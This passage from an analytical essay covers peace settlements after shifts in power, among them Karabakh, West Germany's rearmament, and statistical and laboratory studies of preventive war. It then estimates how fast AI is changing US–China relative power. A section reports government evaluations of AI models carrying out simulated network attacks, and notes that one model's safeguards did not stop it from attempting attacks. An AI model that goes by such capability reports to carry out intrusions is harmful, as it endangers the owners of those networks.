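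In the models, the weaker side concedes when both sides know the facts. Armenia did not, partly because of pride and domestic politics, as Ter-Petrosyan's resignation shows, and partly because of overconfidence after the victory of 1994. There was also a commitment problem. The seven districts protected Karabakh, so returning them would have made it easier for Azerbaijan to attack again, and Azerbaijan could not have bound itself not to. Events after 2020 suggest that the fear of another attack was reasonable, since the Karabakh Armenians lost the rest of their territory three years after losing the districts.

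But refusing to concede did not protect them either. An agreement in 1997 might have brought international peacekeepers and some legal status for Karabakh, which would probably have been better than what its people got. We cannot know whether Azerbaijan would have kept to it as its oil revenue grew.

The timing also depended on outside powers, as well as on the strength of the two armies. Turkey backed Azerbaijan openly in 2020, and by 2023 Russia was heavily committed to its war with Ukraine and on bad terms with the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan.

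The two countries have moved towards peace since then but have not signed a treaty. On 8 August 2025 their leaders signed a declaration at the White House, and their foreign ministers initialled the text of an agreement in which each country gives up its claims to the other's territory. A year later the three governments reported a stable border (Armenian Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement of the United States of America, the Republic of Armenia*, 2026). Close to 60,000 tons of goods had crossed Azerbaijan to or from Armenia, and the Minsk Group had dissolved at the request of both sides.

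Azerbaijan will not sign the peace treaty until Armenia changes its constitution, which refers to an older document that calls for union with Karabakh. Its foreign minister said in July 2026 that the two sides could sign the day after the change took effect (Ashirov, 2026, *Azerbaijan says peace treaty with Armenia could be signed immediately*). Armenia published a draft without the reference on 23 November 2026. Pashinyan needs the votes of at least six opposition legislators to call a referendum on it, and the main opposition parties have so far rejected the draft (Papachristou, 2026, *Armenia proposes new constitution in step towards peace with Azerbaijan*). He has promised to resign if voters reject it.

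These terms match the balance of power much better than those of 1994, so Azerbaijan has less to gain by fighting. But Armenia is conceding to a stronger neighbour that could later ask for more. Pashinyan predicts that peace will be "irreversible" once the constitution is in place. An American-Armenian company is to develop the planned transit route across southern Armenia, which would give the United States a commercial stake in keeping the peace, though that is much weaker than a promise to fight.

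### German recovery after 1945

West Germany recovered faster after 1945 than the Weimar Republic had after 1919, and it rearmed with its neighbours' agreement. Its economy grew by about 8 percent a year in the 1950s. The occupying powers at first capped its steel output at about 11 million tons a year, but by 1960 West Germany was making 34 million, twice as much as France and about 50 percent more than the whole German Reich had made in 1938. It had no army in 1954, but by 1964 its army was one of the largest in western Europe. No war followed, and by the end of the Cold War France had no reason to plan for one.

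The settlement took several years to build. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed what became the European Coal and Steel Community, which he hoped would make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". Six countries signed the treaty creating it in April 1951. Germans had a reason to accept the Community's supervision of their coal and steel because the other members accepted the same supervision of theirs.

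Rearmament was harder for France to accept. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States wanted German soldiers to help defend western Europe. France proposed a European army that would include German units, with no separate German national army. The French parliament rejected the treaty to create it in August 1954, partly because many deputies did not want to merge the French army into it and partly because Britain would not be a member.

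The Paris Agreements of 23 October 1954 replaced that plan. West Germany regained most of its sovereignty and joined NATO, through which the United States had promised to help defend western Europe. In return it agreed not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory and never to use force to reunify Germany or change its borders. It could have twelve divisions and about half a million men, all under NATO command, and an agency of the new Western European Union would check that it kept to its arms limits. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of most of its European partners. The United States kept about 250,000 soldiers in West Germany for most of the Cold War.

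In December 1954 the French parliament approved these terms by 287 votes to 260, a narrow margin that shows how much fear remained nine years after the war. The same deputies had rejected a plan that controlled German troops more tightly but included no British commitment. They now accepted a German national army with British and American troops beside it. This suggests that the commitment of allied troops made the difference, but doesn't prove it, because the deputies had also disliked giving up their own army under the earlier plan.

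The allies later loosened the terms without losing control. Voters in the Saar, a coal region that France had separated from Germany after the war, rejected a European status in 1955. France accepted the result, and the Saar joined West Germany in 1957. The Western European Union removed its last limits on West German conventional weapons in the 1980s. When Germany reunified in 1990, it confirmed its eastern border, renewed its promise not to have nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and agreed to keep its armed forces below 370,000. After 1919, by contrast, the Allies withdrew the troops who could enforce the treaty before Germany had accepted its eastern borders.

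Several other things may have kept the peace. The Soviet Union threatened both France and West Germany, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. The division of Germany had already removed much of the old imbalance, since West Germany had about 50 million people in 1950 to France's 42 million. Germany had suffered total defeat, and West Germany had become a stable democracy whose voters grew richer every year under the settlement. France tested its own nuclear weapon in 1960, which made any future German attack on it far more dangerous.

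The Soviet Union also had reason to fear German rearmament, and no settlement with the West reassured it. It founded the Warsaw Pact days after West Germany joined NATO, and in 1958 it provoked a long crisis over Berlin. But American nuclear weapons would have made a preventive war against West Germany ruinous, and in the model a very destructive war is not worth starting, however large the shift in power.

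### Rising states that attacked

| Settlement | How power moved | Who attacked first | Foreign troops available to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Toward the United States, sharply after 1940 | Japan, the declining state | None |
| Algiers, 1975 | Toward Iraq in 1979, probably not for long | Iraq, at its strongest | None |
| Karabakh, 1994 | Toward Azerbaijan for 26 years | Azerbaijan, the rising state | None until 2020, then about 2,000 Russians |
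| Paris, 1954 | Toward West Germany | Nobody | More than 300,000 American, British and other allied troops |

In the preventive-war model, the declining state attacks because the rising state does better by waiting. Only Japan fits this pattern cleanly. Iraq, much like Germany in 1939, had gained strength since the settlement and expected to lose it again, while Azerbaijan waited until it could win.

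The power shift alone does not explain Azerbaijan's attack, since the weaker side could have made concessions. The other cause may have been Armenian politics, overconfidence or the military value of the districts, and the record does not show which mattered most. Revising the terms quickly might have prevented that war, but it would not have reassured Japan in 1941 or Iraq in 1980, whose leaders feared the terms they would get later. A settlement therefore needs a way to satisfy a state that has grown stronger and to protect one that has grown weaker.

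West Germany's neighbours had that protection. France could count on American and British forces that were already in Germany and would be in any war from the first day. German growth barely changed Germany's odds of winning a war against all of them, so the relevant Δ stayed small even though German industry and the German army grew quickly. The same troops protected West Germany from the Soviet Union, so it did not need to build a much larger army or nuclear weapons of its own. West Germany and its neighbours could therefore let each other grow stronger without relying only on promises.

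None of the other settlements had an outside power both able and willing to protect it. Japan and the United States had no stronger power to hold them to the naval treaty, and either could leave it on two years' notice. Algeria had mediated between Iran and Iraq but could not have defended either of them. The Russian force in Karabakh shows that foreign troops are not enough. It was small, its mandate ran for only five years at a time, and by 2023 Russia was unwilling to fight Azerbaijan. The United States stayed in West Germany for its own reasons, chiefly to counter the Soviet Union.

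The comparison cannot separate the effect of the troops from that of the common enemy, since West Germany's neighbours had both. Choosing four well-known cases by how they ended also makes it easy to find a pattern. The comparison does suggest that such a guarantee would be hardest to arrange when the strongest state is the one others fear. In 1954 the United States could reassure France about Germany because it was much stronger than both. In 1922 the United States was the power whose growth Japan had to fear, and no other state was strong enough to protect Japan from it.

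## What do statistics and experiments show?

Four settlements picked for their fame cannot show how often a power shift leads to war. Researchers have therefore compared larger numbers of wars, ceasefires and rivalries, and have had students play out the bargaining problem for money. Most of the results support the theory. The experiments give good evidence that people fight more when a rising player cannot commit itself to a deal, although the effect is smaller than the models predict. The evidence from real wars is weaker. It suggests power shifts make war more likely but gives no reliable estimate of how much.

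### After a ceasefire

One test is to follow former enemies after a ceasefire and see which go back to war. The usual method, hazard analysis, estimates how a given factor changes the yearly risk of failure among ceasefires that have held so far. Small changes in this risk add up. If 5 percent of surviving ceasefires failed each year, it would take nearly 14 years for half of them to fail. At 10 percent, it would take less than 7.

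Suzanne Werner's *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) compared three explanations of renewed war: the settlement left the original issues unresolved, nobody enforced it, or one side came to want different terms. Her results favoured the third. Relative power changes after the signing, and the side that has gained can expect better terms from another war.

This supports the lag account, in which the terms fall behind the balance of power. It is weaker evidence for preventive war, because either side could have restarted the fighting after a power shift.

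Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, examined whether ceasefire terms fit the balance of power from the start. They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if they resulted from outside pressure, and that they lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently gone one way.

Both results fit the bargaining model. A state that is winning when outsiders force a truce may get less than it could expect from fighting on, so it has a reason to resume the war once the pressure lifts. Battles that all go the same way help peace last because they leave both sides with similar estimates of who would win the next war, whereas after mixed outcomes each side can believe it was about to win.

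One weakness of the finding on outside pressure is that outsiders do not choose at random which wars to stop. They press hardest when a war threatens to spread, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, and the rivalries behind such wars may be more likely to lead to fighting again, whoever arranges the truce. The finding also covers only pressure to stop fighting, not lasting guarantees like the one that allied troops gave West Germany's neighbours.

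Researchers disagree about whether the written agreement matters. Virginia Page Fortna studied 48 ceasefires from 1946 to 1997. States might sign strong agreements only when peace is likely to last anyway, so she controlled for relative capabilities, how decisive the victory was and how deadly the war was. Peace still lasted longer under stronger agreements, such as those with demilitarised zones and outside guarantees.

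Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to cover all ceasefires in wars between states from 1914 to 2001, and found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. They also tested the effects of postwar changes in the balance of power, past conflicts and types of government, among other factors. Their main finding was that peace lasts longer when the victor replaces the loser's government. This effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy.

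Replacing a government is one way around a commitment problem, since the victor no longer has to rely on the promises of the people it fought. West Germany is a prominent example, and its new government is another reason for its peaceful recovery, besides the allied troops and the common enemy. But a victor can usually impose a government only after winning overwhelmingly, and a country that has lost so badly may be unable to fight again for many years. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the new government from that of the defeat.

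Small samples probably explain part of the disagreement. Forty-eight ceasefires are not many for comparing the effects of half a dozen causes, and several come from the same rivalries, such as those between Israel and its neighbours or between India and Pakistan. Adding or dropping a few cases can change the result.

### Who attacks whom?

Ceasefire studies start from states that have already fought, so testing whether power shifts cause wars in general means also looking at pairs of states that have not. Bell and Johnson (2015) included such pairs in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*. They built a statistical model to forecast relative power and used it to estimate each state's future chance of beating the other. When a state's expected chance of winning rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it.

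This is the best statistical evidence for the commitment account, because it shows that states with good prospects are at greater risk of attack. That would not be so if wars came only from rising states that wanted better terms. However, the researchers made the forecast, and the leaders who made the decisions could have expected something very different. No model built from economic and military data would reproduce Hitler's belief that Germany was running out of land.

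Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, looked for pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 in which the weaker state's GDP had changed by at least 20 percent relative to the stronger one's over roughly a decade. He kept only the pairs in which the declining state's planners saw the other state as their main enemy in a region. Twelve cases met these conditions, and ten ended in war. The declining state attacked in six of those wars and the rising state in four.

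Lee argues that military plans explain why some declining states attack and others do not. Under a manoeuvre strategy, an army goes around or through the enemy's line to cut off its forces, and hopes for a quick victory with few losses. Under an attrition strategy, it wears the enemy down in frontal battles.

| Declining state's strategy | Cases | Declining state attacked | Rising state attacked | No war |
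|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In terms of the bargaining model, a manoeuvre plan lowers d, because the declining state expects a short war. It also makes the shift in power larger, because the plan will stop working once the rising state has enough troops to cover its weak points. The declining state then loses its best way of winning as well as its lead in numbers. Lee adds that such plans depend on secrecy, so the rising state underestimates its opponent and offers too little.

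The rows differ sharply, but causation may partly run the other way, because a government that has decided to attack will look for a plan that promises a quick victory. Lee replies that wanting such a plan is not enough, since making one takes good intelligence and skilled officers, and armies have often had to fall back on attrition. That is true, but some of the five may already have been inclined to fight when their generals drew up the plans.

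His twelve cases are strong evidence against the older idea that war comes when a rising state catches up with the leader. War broke out in four of the six cases where the rising state roughly equaled or overtook its rival, and in all six where it did not. The rising state attacked after catching up in only two cases, both involving Germany and Britain.

But ten wars in twelve cases overstates the usual risk of a power shift. Lee selected only pairs in which the declining state already saw the other as its main enemy, which left out many shifts that worried nobody. Most of his periods also end in the year a war began, so the outcome affected where he ended them. The cases are not independent, since eight of the ten wars were parts of the two world wars. He also excluded the Cold War because nuclear weapons might change the logic, though he notes two large shifts between the United States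 and the Soviet Union after 1945, neither of which led to war between them.

### Why some wars last so long

If commitment problems cause wars, they should affect how wars end. Weisiger sorts the wars between states over the past two centuries by length and death rate. The median war lasted about four months. Only 10 percent lasted more than a year and had a high death rate, but these caused 86 percent of all battle deaths.

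He argues that commitment problems produce most of these very destructive wars. When a war starts because two governments disagree about who would win, fighting settles the question, and intense fighting settles it sooner. When leaders start a war that their public would not have chosen, they can keep it going only while they can persuade people that it serves the country. But when a state fights because it fears a rival's future growth, no battle short of a crushing victory removes that fear. Unless it loses, a declining state will usually keep fighting until it has stopped the growth or the growth has already happened. Stopping the growth takes much more than a border province, so the state's demands are large from the start.

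The other side's reaction can make the war even harder to end. A state that attacks out of fear often overestimates its target's hostility. The target knows it had no hostile plans, so it concludes that the attacker's fears are an excuse for conquest. It then refuses to make any agreement with the attacker's current leaders and demands their removal. Weisiger calls this a dispositional commitment problem, because the distrust comes from the other side's perceived character and not from a coming shift in power. He finds that this distrust leads to demands for unconditional surrender. One example is the war of the 1860s in which Paraguay fought Argentina and Brazil for six years and most likely lost more than half its population.

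Weisiger's statistical tests and case studies support the link between commitment problems and long, deadly wars. The argument also explains differences between wars that the size of the states does not explain. Prussia and Austria, both great powers, fought for less than two months in 1866, with one decisive battle, while Iran and Iraq, which were not great powers, fought for eight years.

It is hard to decide which wars involved a commitment problem. Historians have examined the months before July 1914 in great detail, and in so many documents it is easy to find leaders worrying about the future. Few people have searched as hard for such fears before short, obscure wars. Long wars also give leaders time to redefine their aims. Other researchers think that the size of a war is close to random. Weisiger cites Lars-Erik Cederman, who starts from the observation that war deaths follow a power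 law, a pattern in which a few events are far larger than the rest. Weisiger objects that this leaves out leaders' repeated decisions during a war to settle or fight on.

The evidence also doesn't show how often power shifts lead to war. Even if commitment problems caused all of the most destructive wars, peace settlements might survive most power shifts.

### What the data miss

Most statistical studies of relative power use the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's share of the world total on six items: population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. A rise from 5 to 10 percent in a state's share of the world's steel output raises its score exactly as much as the same rise in its share of the world's soldiers. The extra soldiers could fight next month, but the extra steel might take years to affect the state's military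 strength.

The index also omits factors that decided several of the cases in earlier sections. It does not count allies, so it would not include Turkey's support for Azerbaijan in 2020. It also does not measure the quality of weapons, and a state's first nuclear bomb would barely change its score.

GDP, which Lee uses, has the same kind of problem. He lists Japan as the declining state against Russia from 1880 to 1904 because Russia's economy was growing faster, but in those years Japan was building the army and navy that defeated Russia. Lee chose economic shifts because he thinks military power follows wealth in the long run. But if Debs and Monteiro are right that most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate investment in arms, a study of GDP will miss many of the most dangerous shifts.

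The choice of years also affects which state counts as rising. Lee counts Germany as rising relative to Britain from 1925 to 1939, although by the end of that period Hitler expected British rearmament to erase Germany's lead.

A better index would not solve the second problem, which is that states act on the shifts they foresee. Imagine 100 rivalries in which the weaker state could build a weapon that would transform its chances. Suppose 90 never try, because they expect their rivals to attack, and the rivals attack 3 of the 10 that do. The data would contain 10 power shifts and 3 wars, but no shifts in the other 90 rivalries, where the threat of preventive war had its greatest effect. A similar problem arises when states revise their terms early, because the power shift then looks harmless in the data even though the revision may have removed a real danger.

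This kind of selection usually makes power shifts look less dangerous than they would be if states ignored them. A weak correlation between shifts and war is therefore poor evidence against the theory, but it does not support the theory either. If supporters treat every peaceful shift as a successful bargain, the theory cannot be tested.

The third problem is that war and the expectation of war also change relative power. A government that expects to fight in two years will buy weapons now, as Britain did before 1939. The data will then show a power shift followed by a war, even if an existing dispute caused both. After a war, the loser often recovers quickly from a very low point, so the largest changes in relative power may follow the most one-sided victories. If such victories also make peace last longer, a simple comparison could make it seem that large power shifts help peace last.

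### The problem in the laboratory

An experimenter avoids these difficulties by setting the power shift directly and telling both players how large it will be. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) kept the shift the same and varied whether the commitment problem was present, and conflict increased sharply when it was. He also varied whether the players had private information, but this made no significant difference to conflict when power was shifting.

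The second result fits Powell's view that private information is overrated as a cause of war. But the result applies only when power is about to shift, which already gives the players a strong reason to fight. Private information might matter much more if relative power were stable.

A larger experiment, *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. In it, 470 students in Nanjing played a two-stage game with 10 tokens to divide in each stage. In each stage the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. Fighting costs each player 5 tokens, ends the game, and gives the winner the tokens from both stages. The declining player's probability of winning a fight is 0.8 in the first stage and only 0.3 in the second.

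Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player, while accepting an offer in the first stage brings at most 10. Fighting in the second stage would be worth only 1 token and would cancel the tokens received in the first, so the rising player has no reason to offer anything more then. The rising player would be willing to promise 1 or 2 tokens from the second stage, but in the basic version of the game the promise is not binding. A declining player who cares only about the average payoff should therefore always attack.

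The researchers then changed one feature at a time. In one version, the computer automatically carried out the rising player's promise for the second stage.

| Version of the game | Prediction | Declining players who attacked in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | war | 56.6% |
| Chance of winning starts at 0.7, not 0.8 | peace | 41.0% |
| Promises bind | peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | war | 28.9% |
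| Same partner for all 20 rounds | war | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | war | 71.8% |

Binding promises are the cleanest test of the commitment problem because they leave the odds and the cost of fighting unchanged. They reduced attacks by about 12 percentage points, so the commitment problem has a real effect, but more than three-quarters of the fighting remained when promises were binding. Part of the reason is that rising players often offered too little. Their total offer was below 11 tokens in 42 percent of cases, and declining players then attacked about 60 percent of the time. Declining players still attacked in nearly a third of cases when the offer was 11 or more, perhaps because they liked to gamble or wanted an even larger share.

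Rising players behaved much as the theory predicts. In the basic version, their most common first offer was all 10 tokens. Once they were strong, they offered less than half a token on average. Declining players ignored non-binding promises, so they apparently understood the problem.

Smaller shifts also led to fewer attacks, but this comparison isolates the effect of the shift less well. Lowering the first chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the shift and also makes fighting in the first stage less attractive in itself. Students who never thought about the second stage might have attacked less often for that reason alone.

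The cost of fighting had the clearest effect. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, only 7.8 percent of declining players attacked, and attacks almost disappeared in the later rounds. When fighting cost 1 token, 65 percent attacked even after the largest possible offer. These results agree with the models.

Talking helped more than binding promises did, which the theory does not predict. Players who chatted often agreed to split everything equally, either with 5 tokens each in both stages or with all 10 for the declining player first and all 10 for the rising player afterwards. Many pairs kept to the plan of 5 tokens each, though nothing forced the rising player to do so. This may be easier for two strangers with 10 tokens at stake than for two governments whose successors can break an agreement, so the result is encouraging but not a good guide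 to diplomacy.

Abbink and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Dustin Tingley, who varied how much the future counted in a game with no fixed end. Players fought more when the future counted for more. This is one of the models' stranger predictions, and it is hard to explain with a simple taste for fighting.

The students earned about $10 each, and the researchers admit that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing millions of lives. The experiments can still be useful with small stakes because the models depend on the ratio of costs to gains. A more serious limit is that the students knew the odds exactly, so they did not have to guess how strong a rival would be in ten years or decide whether a weapons programme existed. Nor did they have to persuade a cabinet. The game also did not let the rising player attack, so it cannot represent a war like Azerbaijan's in 2020.

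In newer work, the shift in power depends on the players' own choices. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, registered an experiment in which closer economic ties give the players more to share but speed up the rising player's growth, which the declining player can slow with sanctions. They predict that moderate ties will lead to war because power shifts quickly while sanctions are still weak. They expect very close ties to keep the peace because a rising player with so much to lose from sanctions will make better offers.

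## How fast is AI changing relative power?

Unlike the players in the laboratory, governments competing over AI don't know exactly how large the coming power shift will be. Researchers can measure how well AI models perform and how many chips each country has, but nobody has converted these measurements into a country's chance of winning a war.

Rapid AI progress shifts relative power only if it strengthens one rival's armed forces more than the other's. Most of the measurements compare the United States and China, the two leading AI powers (states whose AI is strong enough that a settlement could not hold without them).

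### The gap between American and Chinese models

One of the most detailed public estimates comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best publicly available models (CAISI, 2026).

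CAISI estimates the abilities of AI models from their results on the same tasks. It assumes that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)) chance of solving a task of difficulty b, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

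DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, although CAISI is part of the government of the United States, one of the two rivals. The measured gap depends heavily on the test. On one mathematics contest the two models scored 100 and 97 percent, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language they scored 78 and 44 percent.

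This helps to explain why other measures suggested that the gap was narrowing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October. Percentage gaps shrink when both sides approach full marks on a test, so these figures are compatible with a steady lag of eight months.

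In November, reports began to suggest that the American lead was growing. Chinese developers had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and American labs moved against all three that month, and the American lead is growing from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. The technology writer Dan Wang estimates six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

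The gap may be widening, but it is too early to tell. A developer that loses access to chips in November will probably keep releasing models trained on its old supply for some months. CAISI also compares only released models, while American labs test stronger ones privately.

Over a longer period the gap has narrowed a lot. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2026 that China had gone from being up to five years behind to only a few months. An American official who looked at the benchmark percentages in October could have concluded that the United States was declining relative to China, while a Chinese official who looked at chip supplies a month later could have concluded the opposite.

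### Computing capacity

The gap in computing capacity is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Wang puts it at seven to one.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out how many chips the buildings could run. They put the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest in China, but the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity.

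Horinger's capacity grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 by early 2028. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. If that continues, Horinger will fall from 7 percent of the largest site's capacity to about 3 percent, even as its own capacity grows by three-quarters.

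A single site is a poor guide to a whole country's capacity, and Chinese firms also use chips abroad through cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this foreign capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity, but China could lose this capacity if the United States or the host countries cut off access.

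American decisions therefore strongly affect the size of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Without such exports, China depends on Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up.

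### Network attacks and falling costs

Attacking computer networks is the AI capability closest to military use that outsiders regularly test. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures how far models get through an attack without human help. One of these simulations, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

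A Chinese model managed it three months later, though much less reliably. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models used 20 on average to take full control of the target program, while Kimi K3 did not take full control with any of them.

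On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. A real network would be harder to attack than "The Last Ones", which, as UK AISI and CAISI point out, has a planted way in, no active defenders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results therefore do not show that any of these models could break into a defended military system. But Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

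Falling costs make a lead in AI harder to keep. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold fall on another. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI. A state can therefore keep its lead only by continuing to advance, because its rivals will soon be able to afford the AI it has today.

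### The cryptography discoveries

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they are restricting access to the research.

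A state that can break codes its rivals still use may be able to read their messages without their knowing, a power shift that counting chips or soldiers would not reveal. There is no public evidence that the United States has used the encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in this way, and the companies describe no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that on 2 December a joint statement by three American agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

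If two developers can make such a discovery within months of each other, a third probably can too. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". But they are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how close together the discoveries were. Both companies also work in the same country with similar chips and methods, so their timing is weaker evidence of how soon a Chinese lab would follow.

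The advantage will last only until others change their codes. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Slower organisations will stay exposed for longer. The US government gave up part of whatever advantage it had by warning everyone, presumably because American networks rely on the same codes. It would have had much less reason to publish a weakness that affected only a rival.

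### From capability to power

Many people who have worked in defence expect AI to change armies slowly. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security experts on behalf of OpenAI, and adoption often came up as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Pruet and colleagues compare AI to electricity, which factory owners at first used only to replace their central source of mechanical power. In February 2026 they judged that AI's output had not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power.

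More recent tests also support caution. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that ranked highest on its own index, real tasks from its office. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. Models that solve famous mathematical problems may still be unreliable at the ordinary staff work that takes up most of an army's time.

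The country that leads in models may not lead in adoption either. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare China with the G7 countries and their partners at each layer of the technology. They rate the two sides level in models and the G7 group dominant in chips and cloud computing, but China ahead in energy and dominant in raw materials and connected devices. If power comes mostly from putting AI into drones and factories, a country with eight-month-old models and more machines to run them in could still gain on its rival.

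Even if procurement is slow, AI could make existing forces vulnerable. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines, which depend on being hard to find. In this scenario, before the last of them had sailed, sensing technology would already be better than it was expected to be by the end of their service lives. A state can lose relative power this way even if its rival builds no new ships.

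Others expect a small lead to grow quickly because AI can do AI research. The 2024 essay series Situational Awareness argues that very capable AI could compress decades of military progress into a few years. Its example is the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and lost the ground war in 100 hours to a coalition with better technology. But the coalition's advantage came from equipment and training built up over decades, so a state that invented better weapons quickly would still need time to make them.

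The data on AI research fit both views. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the coding for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI tested its own products on its own tasks, so the results may overstate their abilities, but the completion rate doubled in seven months on the same measure.

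OpenAI itself says that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen reports. AI currently speeds up research that people direct, a much weaker effect than the compounding argument requires.

Computing power might still widen a small lead. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this allows research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. If neither lab copied the other, an eight-month lag would grow to about fourteen months within a year.

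That has not happened so far. Estimates for late 2026 still put the American lead at six to nine months, which suggests that copying has offset most of the American advantage. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Theft could close the gap faster. Parrack considers the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it could then catch up overnight.

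The gap between America and China also depends on how each country divides its computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China to stay only three to six months behind even with a fifth of America's computing power, because American chips are spread over many companies while China could concentrate its own in one national project. The tightening of November 2026 will help show whether copying has kept the gap small. If the lag grows well beyond nine months by the end of 2027, it probably has.

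### How much changes during one negotiation

The table shows how much AI would advance during four well-known negotiations if recent rates continued. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives doubling times of seven months for software capabilities and five months for cyber capabilities. Such doubling times usually refer to the length of the tasks models can finish, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The last column uses Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold annual fall in cost.

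| Agreement | Talks | Months | Software capability | Cyber capability | Cost of a given result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
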